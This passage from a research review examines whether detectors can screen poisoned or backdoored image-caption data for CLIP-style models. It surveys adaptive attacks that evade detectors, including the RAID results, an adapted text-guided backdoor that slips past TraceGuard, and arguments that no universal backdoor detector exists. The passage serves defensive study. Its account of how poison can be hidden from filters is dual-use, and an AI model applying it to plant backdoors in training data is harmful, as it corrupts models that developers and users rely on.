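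The clearest measurements come from a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-generated images. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on images altered to fool them. One, a linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings, has nearly the same design as Gupta and Passerone's detector. Its AUC was 0.95 on unaltered images but 0.00 on images altered specifically against it by up to 16/255 per colour value, so it ranked almost every generated image as less suspicious than almost every real one. Four other detectors also fell to 0.00, including two that had scored 0.99 on unaltered images. The remaining two fell to 0.03 and 0.05.

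Across several limits, random noise lowered AUC by 10% to 16% of its original value, compared with 65% to 87% for deliberate changes made under the same limits without access to the tested detector. A developer therefore can't establish a detector's robustness by adding random noise to test images.

Keeping the classifier secret offers little protection if the encoder is a version of CLIP. Images altered to fool one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78%, but that of two conventional networks by less than 6%. An unexpected type of encoder might therefore help, but when Eddoubi and colleagues altered images to fool six detectors at once, the AUC of the seventh fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, whichever one they left out. The detector that best resisted this attack was the least accurate on unaltered images, at 63%.

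Performance fell less for linear classifiers on DINOv2 embeddings, which were not used to make the altered images. The AUC of one classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.73. But the study didn't attack these classifiers directly, and Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a detector that passes their test may still fail against an attack designed for it.

These results probably overstate how easily someone could hide poison. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well as the generated ones, which lowers AUC further, but a poisoner can't alter other people's clean images. The study's altered images also only had to fool a detector, whereas poisoned images must also corrupt the model during training.

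### Tests on detectors of adversarial images

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, which compares an image with 70 general prompts, against attacks that took the detector into account. The table shows its AUC in those tests and in ordinary tests using the same type of encoder.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary test | Detector-aware test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
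| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10 | Flow | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The detector's average AUC fell from about 99% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as retaining substantial discrimination. The detector still did better than four simpler ones based on distances or densities in the embedding space, including a nearest-neighbour detector that averaged 69% and 74%. But an AUC of 79% is far too low for screening. If the scores for clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 12% of altered images at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 90% at the original AUC.

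Even these results may be optimistic. The paper gives few details of how much effort went into the detector-aware attacks, and a more persistent attacker might do better. The test also used adversarial examples, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could hide working poison equally well.

There is even less evidence on how most detectors designed for screening perform against an attacker who knows the detector. Gupta and Passerone list three fixed attacks on ordinary classifiers, and the triggers that Stein and colleagues held out were not adapted to the detector. Neither set of results measures how well detection works against an attacker who has downloaded the detector's encoder.

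The outlier method in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* is harder to target in advance because its embeddings come from a model trained on the suspect data. An attacker can't obtain that exact model beforehand but could train a similar one. The paper's threat model, taken from Carlini and Terzis, specifies what poison the attacker can add but not what the attacker knows about the filter.

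### Hiding poison can make it harmless

Li and colleagues gave attackers complete knowledge of TraceGuard, their filter that compares each image-caption pair with similar pairs. They made seven adapted versions of each of three attacks, each with the same amount of poison as the original, and trained three models on each version with and without filtering. The table shows each original attack and one of the adapted versions on which TraceGuard's recall was lowest.

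| Attack | Version | Success without filter | Recall | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadCLIP++ | Original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Adapted | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | Original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Adapted | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-guided backdoor | Original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-guided backdoor | Adapted | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

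TraceGuard missed almost all of the adapted BadCLIP++ poison, but the attack's success rate was almost as low as when Li and colleagues deleted all the BadCLIP++ poison. None of the 14 adapted versions of BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav both evaded TraceGuard and remained effective. Six kept a success rate above 86% without the filter, but TraceGuard found all of their poison. The other eight fell below 10% even without a filter.

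This fits the idea behind TraceGuard, that hiding the traces of effective poison weakens the attack. The text-guided backdoor is the exception. TraceGuard's recall was below 30% for all seven adapted versions of this attack, which still succeeded 12% to 30% of the time after filtering. In the version shown, TraceGuard deleted 12.7% of the poison and 9.9% of the clean data, so it did little better than random deletion.

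The exact success rates are unreliable because they varied widely between training runs, in one case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rise from 26.5% to 33.9% therefore doesn't show that adaptation strengthened the attack. In four of the seven versions, average success was higher after filtering than before, which could also be due to chance. But recall fell by a large amount in every version, and that result doesn't depend on those training runs.

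One possible explanation is that TraceGuard measures only indirect signs of what makes poison effective. Their correlations with each example's estimated effect reached 0.67 for BadCLIP++ but only 0.26 for the text-guided backdoor. An attacker using the text-guided backdoor may be able to change what TraceGuard measures without changing what makes the attack work. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers just two attacks.

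The trade-off could fail in other ways too. Li and colleagues kept the amount of poison fixed, but an attacker might make up for weak, almost undetectable poison by adding more of it. They also say their results don't prove that every successful way of hiding poison must weaken it. A cleverer adaptation of BadCLIP++ might hide the poison without weakening it.

The adapted attacks were designed against the same encoder that TraceGuard used. Switching to another encoder might catch them, but TraceGuard detects much less poison with other encoders, so the developer would lose much of the protection against ordinary attackers.

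### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. To a model, a trigger is just a feature that predicts a label, and clean data is full of such features. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier label the picture "deer", although nobody planted either feature. Khaddaj and colleagues also made a working backdoor with hats as the trigger and correct labels on the poisoned images.

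Their argument rests on examples like these, not on a formal impossibility proof. It is still persuasive, because a detector that knows nothing about where the images came from has no basis for calling one predictive feature malicious and another natural. They divide existing defences by what they assume:

- **Poison is separable.** Outlier methods depend on this, and an informed attacker can design poison that violates it.
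- **The trigger has a known form.** An attacker can choose another, such as a hat.
- **Poison doesn't help with clean images.** Some defences look for examples that don't improve accuracy on the rest of the data. Clean-label poison can improve it.
- **Common features are enough.** Some defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result, but they need the model to do well without rare features. In practice, rare features matter for accuracy, so the guarantees cover very little poison.

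Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. A successful backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without poison and responds clearly with it. An attacker therefore can't avoid this assumption as easily as one about the trigger's shape.

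The tests used CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with between 1.5% and 10% of the images poisoned. Each setting involved training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. In seven settings, the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 97%. In the eighth, the AUC was only 61%, because half of the poisoned images were already enough for the attack to work, so adding one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 99%.

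Those AUCs come from a check that used the poison labels. The detector, which doesn't have those labels, had AUCs between 74% and 96%. That was enough to remove the backdoors. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% in all eight settings, almost the same as on clean images.

Training 100,000 models is infeasible for a web-scale dataset, and those models would have to be trained on the suspect data. The assumption may also fail for web data, which contains many rare but highly predictive patterns, such as the birthday cakes in CC3M. Some of these patterns are probably stronger than a planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, but a developer who deletes all such features may lose useful data.

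Their argument rules out a universal detector, but screening could still be useful if the developer makes reasonable assumptions about clean data, such as that ordinary photographs don't contain PGD noise. The best-hidden triggers also may not be the most useful to an attacker. If a hat were the trigger, ordinary pictures of people in hats could set it off, and the developer might notice.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

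Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a more precise result about small changes to images. In the proof, a detector either names an image's class or rejects the image. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original image correctly and no change of size ε or less makes it accept the image under a wrong class. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything:

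1. Give the altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use that answer.
2. If not, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that answer.

The search always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its class must be correct.

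The search would take far too long to build classifiers this way in practice, but Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a given distance, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Such claims arose mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence of robustness to all attacks.

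Gupta and Passerone's results on PGD images illustrate the check. If their radius of 0.1 applies to colour values from 0 to 1, detecting nearly every harmful change within it would imply that a near-perfect classifier exists for changes of up to about 13/255. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 5% accuracy at that distance. If the radius applies to rescaled values, the distance is about 3/255, where the best accuracy was probably between 30% and 55%. The comparison is rough because Gupta and Passerone used only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes classification much easier. They also don't claim to detect every possible change. Even so, their results aren't evidence that their detector would stop an informed attacker.

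The theorem applies to only some kinds of poison. It covers small changes that make a network misread an image, so it is relevant to poison like Shadowcast's. It doesn't cover false captions, which leave the image unchanged. It also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that lets the proof add the two distances. And a filter doesn't need to catch altered images that would do no harm in training.

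The theorem shows that a large advance in robust detection would imply a similar advance in robust classification, unless unlimited computing at the time of use turns out to make classifiers much more robust. It does not rule out robust detection. Partial robustness is possible now, but it protects a web-scale dataset less than one might expect from the percentage of images it covers. If a detector were robust for half of all images, an attacker who needs only a few hundred could choose them from the other half.
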